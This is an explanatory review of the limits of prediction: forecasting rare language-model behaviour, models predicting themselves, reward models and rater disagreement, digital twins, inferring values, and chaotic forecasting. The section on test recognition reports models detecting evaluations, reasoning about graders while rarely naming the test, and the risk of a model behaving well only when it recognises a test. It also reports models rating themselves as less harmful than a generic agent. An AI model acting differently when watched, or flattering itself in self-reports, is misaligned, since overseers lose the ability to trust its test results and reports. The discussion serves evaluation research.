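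Jones and colleagues also gave a model up to 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast matters most. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 for their forecast and 0.18 for the simpler method.

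The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same population. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. Even with a fixed population, the extrapolation can fail if the riskiest queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries will miss that phrase 99% of the time, and its ten highest scores will then contain no sign of it. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to estimating the temperature at the bottom of a lake from measurements near the surface. That estimate can also be wrong, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly.

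### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model what it would do would take much less compute than measuring its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well nine models forecast their own behaviour, three of them both with and without reasoning. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking company policy, each covering many conditions. In the flattery test, for instance, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A forecast scores well if it correlates with the model's actual rates across conditions.

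Because the measured rates are noisy, the researchers also estimated a noise ceiling for each evaluation and model. The last column shows the median share of that ceiling each forecast reached.

| Basis of the forecast | Mean correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.27 |
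| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Seeing the test questions improved the predictions, but models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The other models' answers may have done better partly because averaging cancels some random error. In a further check that avoids this problem, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so the answers seem to describe AI assistants in general.

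In some tests, little was specific to any one model, because the same conditions were hard for all of them. But in the tests of company policy, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to each model, and self-prediction was still poor. The developer could find the missing facts by running the model on the questions, but the model itself apparently has no easy way to look them up.

Records of past behaviour contain some of this information, but models had no advantage in using their own. When models saw their own measured rates on other conditions, their forecasts reached 0.19, while those of a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

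The answers were also biased. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent in the same situation. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

For a developer who cannot test a situation directly, measurements on similar models are therefore better evidence than the model's word.

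### Learning to read a model from its traces

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read one trace of a model's written reasoning and predict how likely the model is to give the same answer again and how much its answer depends on each part of the prompt. To get the training labels, they ran the model ten times on every prompt and ten times on every version with a part removed. Each forecaster started from a copy of the model's weights.

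The forecaster's predictions for the small model Qwen3.5-2B had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the rate of repeated answers and 0.65 with the effect of removing parts of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 read the same traces and reached 0.27 and 0.52, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.22 and 0.42. The forecasters used less than a ten-thousandth of the large models' compute when predicting. The large models lacked examples of how Qwen's traces relate to its later behaviour.

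The ceiling here is below 1 because each label for repeated answers comes from at most nine other runs. If the true rate is 50%, the label will typically be off by about 17 percentage points.

Seeing the written reasoning helps forecasters much more in predicting repeated answers than in predicting the effect of removing parts of the prompt. In experiments with a larger model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, hiding the reasoning cut the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32 for repeated answers, but only from 0.72 to 0.71 for prompt removal. Forecasters also need examples from the right kind of task. On data sets they had not trained on, they predicted repeated answers with correlations between 0.01 and 0.24. A short round of extra training raised these to between 0.19 and 0.54.

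Researchers can forecast even earlier, before the model has written a word, by using its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-9B while it read a prompt, and trained a second network to use them to predict Qwen's average activations while answering. They used 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each.

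The forecasts reached an R² of 0.88 on new prompts from the same source, 0.76 on a collection of odd AI behaviour, and 0.72 on a collection of strict formatting instructions. The target is an average over only four answers, so sampling noise keeps the highest achievable R² somewhat below 1. A linear formula levelled off early, at 0.78 on the original source, while the network kept improving up to the largest training set. A variant that predicts a whole distribution could rank prompts by how much their answers would vary (a correlation of 0.83), although it overestimated the variation by about half.

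A high R² for activations doesn't guarantee good forecasts of misbehaviour, since much of the variation may reflect the answer's topic or language. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained detectors for four groups of unwanted behaviour on the activations of real answers, then applied them to the forecasts. This worked better in all four groups than detecting the behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though sometimes only slightly. By the data processing inequality, the forecast cannot contain more information about the answer than the prompt's activations do. The gain must come from what the second network learned from its examples, which made that information easier to use.

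Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5, predicted those of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. As with the self-predictions, much of what these methods can predict is common to many models.

### When a model recognizes a test

All these tests predict real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It recognised most of the tests by exam-style questions and similar cues. METR's *Notes* describe a related result from November 2026. Across 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, recent models are increasingly able to tell which kind of test they are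 given, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

Good test results are very weak evidence of how a model will behave in use if it recognizes tests and behaves well because of that. Recognition that doesn't change its behavior isn't a problem. Suppose a bad model would misbehave on 1% of ordinary prompts, and a developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model can't recognize tests, its chance of passing them all is about one in 23,000. If it recognizes 99% of them and behaves well in those, its chance is 90%. In the second case, if the model passed every test, a developer who initially thought it equally likely to be good or bad would still see a 48% chance that it was bad.

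The developer could regain the lost evidence by running a hundred times as many tests, provided the unrecognized tests resemble real use. But if the model recognizes every test, its results will be the same whether it is good or bad, so more tests won't help.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether the model has noticed that it is being tested. In tests for reward hacking, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of cases, although a separate copy of the model identified every case as a test. GPT-5.2's reasoning discussed how graders or overseers would judge it in 76% of the test cases, compared with about 0.1% of real and simulated conversations.

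When developers test everyday behaviour, using real prompts removes most of the cues that reveal a test. Real prompts are less useful for dangerous situations that hardly ever arise, because there are few real conversations to copy. Developers then have to invent the scenario, which makes it easier to recognize as a test.

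## Predicting human preferences

Developers find out what people want by asking some of them and predicting the preferences of the rest. They can't run a copy of a user to see how that person behaves, as they can with a finished model.

Predicting human preferences involves both predicting which option a person will pick and inferring what the person values. For example, someone who has tried for years to give up smoking may still buy cigarettes every morning. A forecaster could predict every purchase and still not know whether the person would welcome help quitting.

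### Reward models

Developers usually train assistants on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, write as

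P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the log loss on the raters' actual choices.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Raters often disagree about the same pair of answers, so no predictor can match all of them. Suppose a share p of raters prefer the more popular answer. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

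a = p² + (1 − p)²

A perfect predictor of the majority view names the more popular answer every time, and matches a random rater with probability p.

The average agreement rate does not fully determine this ceiling. Suppose two raters agree 73% of the time. If every pair of answers divides raters in the same proportion, p is 0.84 and the ceiling is 84%. But raters might instead be unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The agreement rate is again 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%, but now the ceiling is also 73%. For an average agreement rate A,

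A ≤ ceiling ≤ ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

The lower limit holds because p is never smaller than a. The upper limit holds because p rises more and more slowly as a increases, so spreading the disagreement unevenly can only lower the average p.

Early RLHF studies found agreement rates close to the one in this example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, reports 72.6% for the raters who produced its training data and 77.3% for a separate group. Newer studies report similar rates. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026),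 three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.

| What raters compared | Agreement | Ceiling against single votes |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | 73% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT answers, training raters, 2022 | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT answers, separate raters, 2022 | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| Helpfulness, 2024 | 70% | 70–82% |
| Harmlessness, 2024 | 86% | 86–92% |
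| Research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 71–83% |

Percentages make agreement look higher than it is, because two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time. Kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.43 for the research reports. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found values of 0.27 and 0.39 in two data sets where raters also stated how strong their preference was.

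The highest accuracy that a model trained on the labels in the study of research reports could reach is at least the 71.4% agreement rate, though the study treats that rate as a practical upper bound. The study's model scored 65.7%, so it could still gain between 6 and 17 points against single votes. If the test labels are majority votes of three experts, which are less noisy, it could gain up to 26 points. The agreement rate alone cannot show that genuinely ambiguous pairs, rather than limited model capacity, cause most of the remaining error, as the study concludes, though this may be true.

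Counting unanimous votes would not help either, because with three raters that count follows from the agreement rate. A fourth rater adds a little information. In the 73% example, four raters would be unanimous on 50% of the pairs if disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, and on 53% if it is concentrated in some of them. Detecting that difference would take about a thousand pairs.

Another common estimate of the ceiling is too high. *TASTE* (2026), a data set of designers' preferences for AI-generated graphics, reports a ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of five raters who voted with the majority. Each rater's vote counts toward the majority it is compared with, so five raters who chose by coin toss would score 69%, even though nobody could predict their choices more than half the time.

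The ceiling on how accurately preferences can be predicted also falls as AI systems improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) studies which of two artificial voice recordings listeners prefer. On pairs with a clear majority, 88.7% of listeners sided with the majority when the recordings had many audible flaws, but only 76.4% did when the recordings came from modern commercial systems. Even 76.4% may be too high, because most of the majorities on commercial pairs may have arisen by chance. When the researchers randomly split the fifteen listeners for each of these pairs into two groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time. The same could happen with chatbots. As their answers get closer in quality, each comparison carries less information about what people want, and a larger reward model cannot recover the missing information.

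### Why raters disagree

If half of all raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, two random raters will agree half the time, as would two people tossing coins. A predictor that knows each rater's taste could be right every time, but knowing more about the people tossing coins wouldn't help it predict their tosses. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking the same people again and checking whether their answers change.

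*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so with answers from current models. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". By the formula above, a predictor that knew each person's usual choice would be right between 68% and 80% of the time. The sample is small, with a standard error of about five points, but the result suggests that much of the disagreement among raters comes from people who would not repeat their own choices.

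Other disagreement comes from *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not among the reward model's inputs. The rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool choices anonymously, and so are the date and the instructions when they are left out. One Anthropic data set combines comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and the inputs to a model trained on the mixture don't include which standard a rater applied. Developers could record all of this information. The paper also counts momentary slips as hidden context, though unpredictable slips are noise.

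They prove that Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This takes no account of how much each person cares. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university admission. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that the information costs 80% of users one unit of value each and gives the other 20% ten units. Showing it has an average value of

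0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

so users as a whole gain from it. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. More anonymous votes would only make the model more certain of this ranking. The missing input is the user's income, along with some measure of how much the information matters to each group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues detect such problems by training a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that an important input is missing, but doesn't supply it. A developer can then favour answers that score well across the whole range. In their tests, this made the reward model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

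Even when the model has facts about the user, it may not correctly predict how they affect the user's choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model was given the question, both answers and the user's personal memories, but predicted strong preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. It chose personalized answers too often. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. A simple statistical model that combined about a dozen features of the answers, trained on other participants' choices, reached 72.8%. The language model had the memories, so it seems to have lacked examples of how people react when answers use them.

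### Larger models and more votes

Wang and colleagues tested what larger reward models can gain. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to predict which answer had received more net votes. They then tested the models on comparisons from other sources:

- In *adversarial* comparisons, one answer contains a planted error, or reads well but misses the point. The loss fell steadily with more training data at every model size.
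- In *objective* comparisons, one answer is correct and the other is wrong. The smallest model failed to improve on any of these tests, while the largest improved on all of them.
- In *subjective* comparisons, people or another AI system chose the answer they preferred. More training data did not lower the loss, and the two larger models performed about equally well.

Part of the apparent information limit in the subjective result came from a mismatch in style. With more training, the models relied less on length and formatting, while many of the people and AI judges in the tests favoured long, heavily formatted answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human comparisons, but more StackExchange data still did not help.

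The StackExchange votes may reflect different tastes from the raters'. The same paper also trained models directly on preference data sets of different sizes. The table shows how accurately the models without StackExchange training predicted votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and how accurately they told right from wrong answers to difficult exam questions.

| Training comparisons | Visitors' votes, 7B | Visitors' votes, 72B | Exam answers, 7B | Exam answers, 72B |
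|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

The tenfold increase in model size added 1.4 to 2.0 points on visitors' votes and 6.7 to 11.1 points on exam answers. Switching from the smallest data set to the largest added about 3 points on the votes, though the data sets also differ in origin and quality.

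If Arena visitors agree with each other about 73% of the time, as many other raters do, the highest accuracy possible for a model that doesn't know who is voting is between 73% and 84%. The best model in the table could therefore gain 5 to 16 points from better training alone. Any further gain would require information about the voter.

### Simulating one person at a time

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied such information in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI voice system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, then answered the same survey questions again two weeks later. A language model read what each participant had said and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The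 paper's revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the main results.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

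Replacing the demographic details with an interview added 9 points when the model stayed the same. Park and colleagues also tested different models on the same interviews. For 50 participants, replacing GPT-4o, released in 2024, with GPT-6.1 Sol raised accuracy by 5 points, to 70%. The older model had therefore failed to use some of the information in the interviews, though the newer one may also have more general information about people. Fine-tuning the smaller model on other people's answers helped about as much as switching to the newer model, improving it by 6.2 points.

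Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. By that measure, the combined simulation scores 92%, while giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. The simulation therefore covers about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to the participants' consistency. Accuracy could also exceed the participants' consistency of 79.5%. When questions have several options, a predictor that knew each person's usual answer would be right between 79.5% and 89% of the time.

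The interviews did not help predict choices in economic games, where participants divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. The combined simulation had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for assuming that everyone makes the average choice. People's choices differed by only 0.21 between the two rounds, so they were fairly stable. The models also predicted that people would maximize their earnings more than they did.

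Simulations of individuals, often called "digital twins", did much worse on unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public data set of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as sharing news articles and applying for jobs, and asked the twins the same questions.

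| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's default answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, so a model can score well by giving everyone a typical answer. The correlation measures how well the model distinguishes one person from another. A correlation of 0.20 means the predictions account for only 4% of the variation between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same pattern in personality questionnaires, where low average errors often came from predictions that would have suited almost anyone.

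Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling the digital twins' answers among the participants would leave the averages unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In their tests, the twins' answers could reproduce average effects but contained little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some scores but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to survey.

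The two sets of results probably differ because the interviews were more closely related to the questions being predicted than the five hundred survey answers were. Park and colleagues removed questions nearly identical to ones in the interview, but the interviews still directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Five hundred answers about personality and finances may contain very little about whether someone would share a particular article. As with life outcomes, a few closely related facts can help prediction more than many distantly related ones.

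Some information may also be present in a model but hard to use. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which training language models to be assistants made them behave less like people, across several model families.

### Why perfect prediction would not reveal values

A forecaster who could predict everything a person would do in any situation still could not work out what the person values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

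They describe a person by a reward function R, which states how much the person values each outcome, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into actions. The resulting behaviour is p(R). Let p be perfectly rational, so that it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Now define an opposite planner, −p, that acts on any values as p would act on their reverse:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

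This planner always takes the worst action by the person's own values. If the values are reversed too, the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A rational person with values R and a perfectly anti-rational person with values −R behave identically in every situation. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and always choose badly. Observing more orders cannot show which is true, because both explanations predict the same orders.

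Reward models have the same ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry formula can include a factor β for how reliably people choose the better answer, so that choices depend on β(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. Changing the sign of β and of every score leaves the predicted choices the same. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive.

Many other accounts also fit the observed behaviour, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce it. One describes a person who values nothing and follows a fixed list of habits.

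Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, but doing so here could favour a wrong account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Reversing both the planner and the values adds almost nothing to that length. The account with no values is probably shorter than a realistic one, which has to separate the person's goals from their biases and mistakes.

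An AI system that acted on the wrong account of a person's preferences could do great harm. Without further assumptions, whatever the system does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the loss is at least half the worst possible. Neither more computation nor more records of the person's behaviour would help.

### Assumptions, other evidence and asking

To infer people's values from their choices, researchers usually assume that people mostly pick what they value, with occasional random mistakes. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic. For example, it makes someone who smokes every day appear to value smoking highly. Some researchers have therefore modeled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred them together with the values.

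Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because behaviour alone can't confirm them. But they observe that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so people must share some of these assumptions. Novels, advice columns and court judgements contain many examples, from which a language model could learn to predict what most people would say someone really wants. It would also learn any mistakes those people share.

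Developers have to make such assumptions even when nobody suspects raters of being anti-rational. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the *WorldPM* results for answer length, they treated a preference for long answers as a distortion. The raters may have mistaken length for thoroughness or wanted the detail. Their choices fit both explanations, but an assistant should write differently depending on which is true.

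*Other kinds of evidence* might rule out some accounts. The proof uses only a person's behavior, while brain research could show how the brain produces a choice. It would be surprising to find that the brain works out the best action in detail and then takes the worst one. But researchers still have to assume how a brain signal relates to what the person values before they can interpret it as desire or regret. Evolution could offer another clue, if many apparent biases were efficient in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach is extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, an assumption they consider certainly false.

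The most obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. But in the formal argument, an answer is another action, so a perfectly anti-rational person who hated tea would also claim to like it. Asking helps if we assume that people usually try to describe themselves truthfully. That assumes much less than a full theory of human error does, and it lets us weigh a smoker's statement that they want to quit against the evidence of their daily purchases.

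### How much people would have to communicate

Even if everyone answers honestly, an AI system may need very many answers. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies this with a model in which a person and an AI system both estimate a function, such as how good each possible state of a task would be. Both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computation. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

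For one task with D possible states, Nayebi proves that they can reach agreement after a number of messages that grows at most in proportion to

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

D can be enormous. A task described by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. If the two sides start with the same beliefs, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson gives a limit proportional to 1/(δε²), which doesn't depend on D.

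The formula is an upper bound, so agreement may take less time than it gives. Nayebi also proves a lower bound that applies to any method of communication. When the number of tasks or participants grows exponentially, the amount of communication required also grows, even with unlimited computation. With limited computation and noisy messages, agreement is still possible but can take exponentially longer.

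These results describe the hardest cases. Human preferences have a lot of structure. For example, someone who dislikes flattery in one email probably dislikes it in the next. A language model trained on human writing also starts with beliefs much closer to its users' than in the general case. Both should reduce how much people have to communicate, but information about whatever is particular to a person still has to come from that person in some form.

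Comparisons between answers provide information about people's preferences slowly. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, as in the even version of the earlier example, a single vote gives at most 0.36 bits of information about which answer most people prefer. The vote also leaves out the rater's reason, which a sentence of explanation might supply.

### Preferences made in the asking

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no preference until someone asks for one, contrary to our assumption so far. They draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Later psychologists found that people often construct a preference when asked for one. For example, people respond differently to a treatment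 described as having a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar effects in two data sets used in alignment research. In PRISM, one rater gave the same routine chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases where a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these to the rater having no real opinion and 32% to the rater forming a preference on the spot. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not measure how common such ratings are overall.

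In PluriHarms, raters judged how harmful requests were. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the same request in different words at 0. A rater's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and that alone could produce part of the difference.

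Some of the inconsistency may also come from carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, and that it depends on the wording and the subject. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal whether raters interpret it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can answer consistently, and their disagreement may come from the word rather than from what they value.

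If people partly construct their preferences as they answer, a forecaster may still be able to predict what someone will say in response to a particular wording, but there may be no single preference across all wordings to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one answer in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. However, the 75% depends on which contexts the developer includes, and the developer can't determine which ones should count by using more compute or collecting more votes.

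## Predicting long-run consequences

An AI system that knew exactly what its users wanted would still have to predict which actions would achieve it, and some effects take years or decades to appear. One obstacle is chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially in systems such as the weather. The rules of a chaotic system can be simple and fully known, so we can sometimes calculate how far ahead anyone could predict it.

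### How fast small errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the state of a chaotic system with an error of δ₀. While the error is still small, it grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt)

where t is the time since the measurement and λ sets the speed. Let Δ be the error at which the forecast becomes no better than a simple base rate, such as the average weather for the time of year. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ gives the forecast horizon:

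T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. Measurements ten times as accurate then extend the forecast horizon by (ln 10)/0.35, or 6.6 days. Extending it by 30 days would require measurements about 33,000 times as accurate.

A coarse simulation adds its own errors, which more computation can remove. Once the simulation is accurate enough, only better measurements let it predict further ahead. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that chaos limits prediction even for a superintelligence with unlimited computation.

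Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of its expected path, it meets the curved surface at an angle that differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has travelled the distance L to the next disc, it is off course by at least

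(2L/R) · d = 5d

After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Making a camera a million times more accurate, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best accuracy quantum mechanics allows. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow an error closer to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller. That would raise the maximum number of predictable bounces from about 12 to about 22, which is still low.

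By the horizon formula, a forecaster could in principle reach any horizon by making δ₀ small enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for the weather even this may be impossible. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so errors in them also grow faster. Suppose errors in features of one size take 5 days to spoil the forecast of features twice as large, and that each halving of size multiplies this time by 0.63, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that starts in extremely small eddies then reaches the largest features after

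5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Measuring ever smaller eddies adds ever smaller terms, so the horizon never exceeds 13.5 days, however small the initial error.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the often-quoted two-week limit to a separate source, a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. It also cites critics who found that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, a criticism Lorenz later accepted. Experiments with more complete models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

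### What limits a weather forecast

A weather forecast can fail because the model is poor or because the forecaster doesn't know the starting state of the atmosphere well enough. Machine-learned models have reduced the first problem. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, was trained on decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In 2023 its developers reported that it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of their measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute. Both kinds of model start from much the same observations, so the conventional forecasts had not used all the information in them.

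Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to study the starting state. They ran the model forward from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They calculated how each starting value had contributed to the error and adjusted the values slightly. They repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

For 732 start times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the average error on day ten by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, skill was statistically detectable for 33 days. It met the usual standard for usefulness, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather, for 27.5 days.

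Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the adjustments used the weather the model was supposed to predict. But if the adjusted starting states are closer to the truth, then much of the ordinary forecast error comes from missing information about the starting state, and the atmosphere's large-scale patterns can be predicted much more than two weeks ahead. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in reconstructions of the atmosphere's state, which is consistent with their being corrections.

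The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. On day four the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted values, so the test may understate how much the adjustments improved the starting states. But Pangu-Weather was also trained on ERA5 and may share some of GraphCast's faults, in which case the test would overstate the improvement. An earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar improvements in both models, but the larger sample did not.

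The improvement may also come from fitting the starting state to the known outcome. In a chaotic system, tiny changes at the start can lead to very different weather, so a starting state can produce the right forecast without being the true one. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustments formed physically sensible patterns, mainly a stronger circulation of air in the tropics. There were also only 1.6% as many adjustable values as values that the longest forecasts had to match. Both points make pure fitting less likely, but they don't establish how much of the improvement came from a more accurate start.

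The model's grid, with points up to 110 km apart, is also too coarse to represent the small eddies in Lorenz's argument, so the model can't test Vonich and Hakim's suggestion that these eddies may have little effect on large-scale weather.

Even if such starting states are accurate, they would be hard to find in time to make a forecast. Adding the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date. In a separate test, small errors in GraphCast doubled about once a day, which would multiply them by about a billion in 30 days. If the real atmosphere behaved that way, a forecast for day 30 would need a starting state accurate to about nine digits, far more than weather instruments can measure. The experiment shows that much better starting states exist for GraphCast, but it doesn't show that anyone could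 find them before the weather happens.

### Stable averages

Nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon on a particular day next July, but the month's average noon temperature will probably be close to that of recent Julys. Heninger and Johnson explain that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the systems' exact paths are not.

Predicting long-run statistics fails for some systems. In a *non-stationary* system, the statistics change unpredictably. In a *multistable* one, the starting state determines which of several lasting patterns the system settles into. The songs in the Music Lab experiment behaved somewhat like a multistable system, because a few early downloads could decide which song became a hit.

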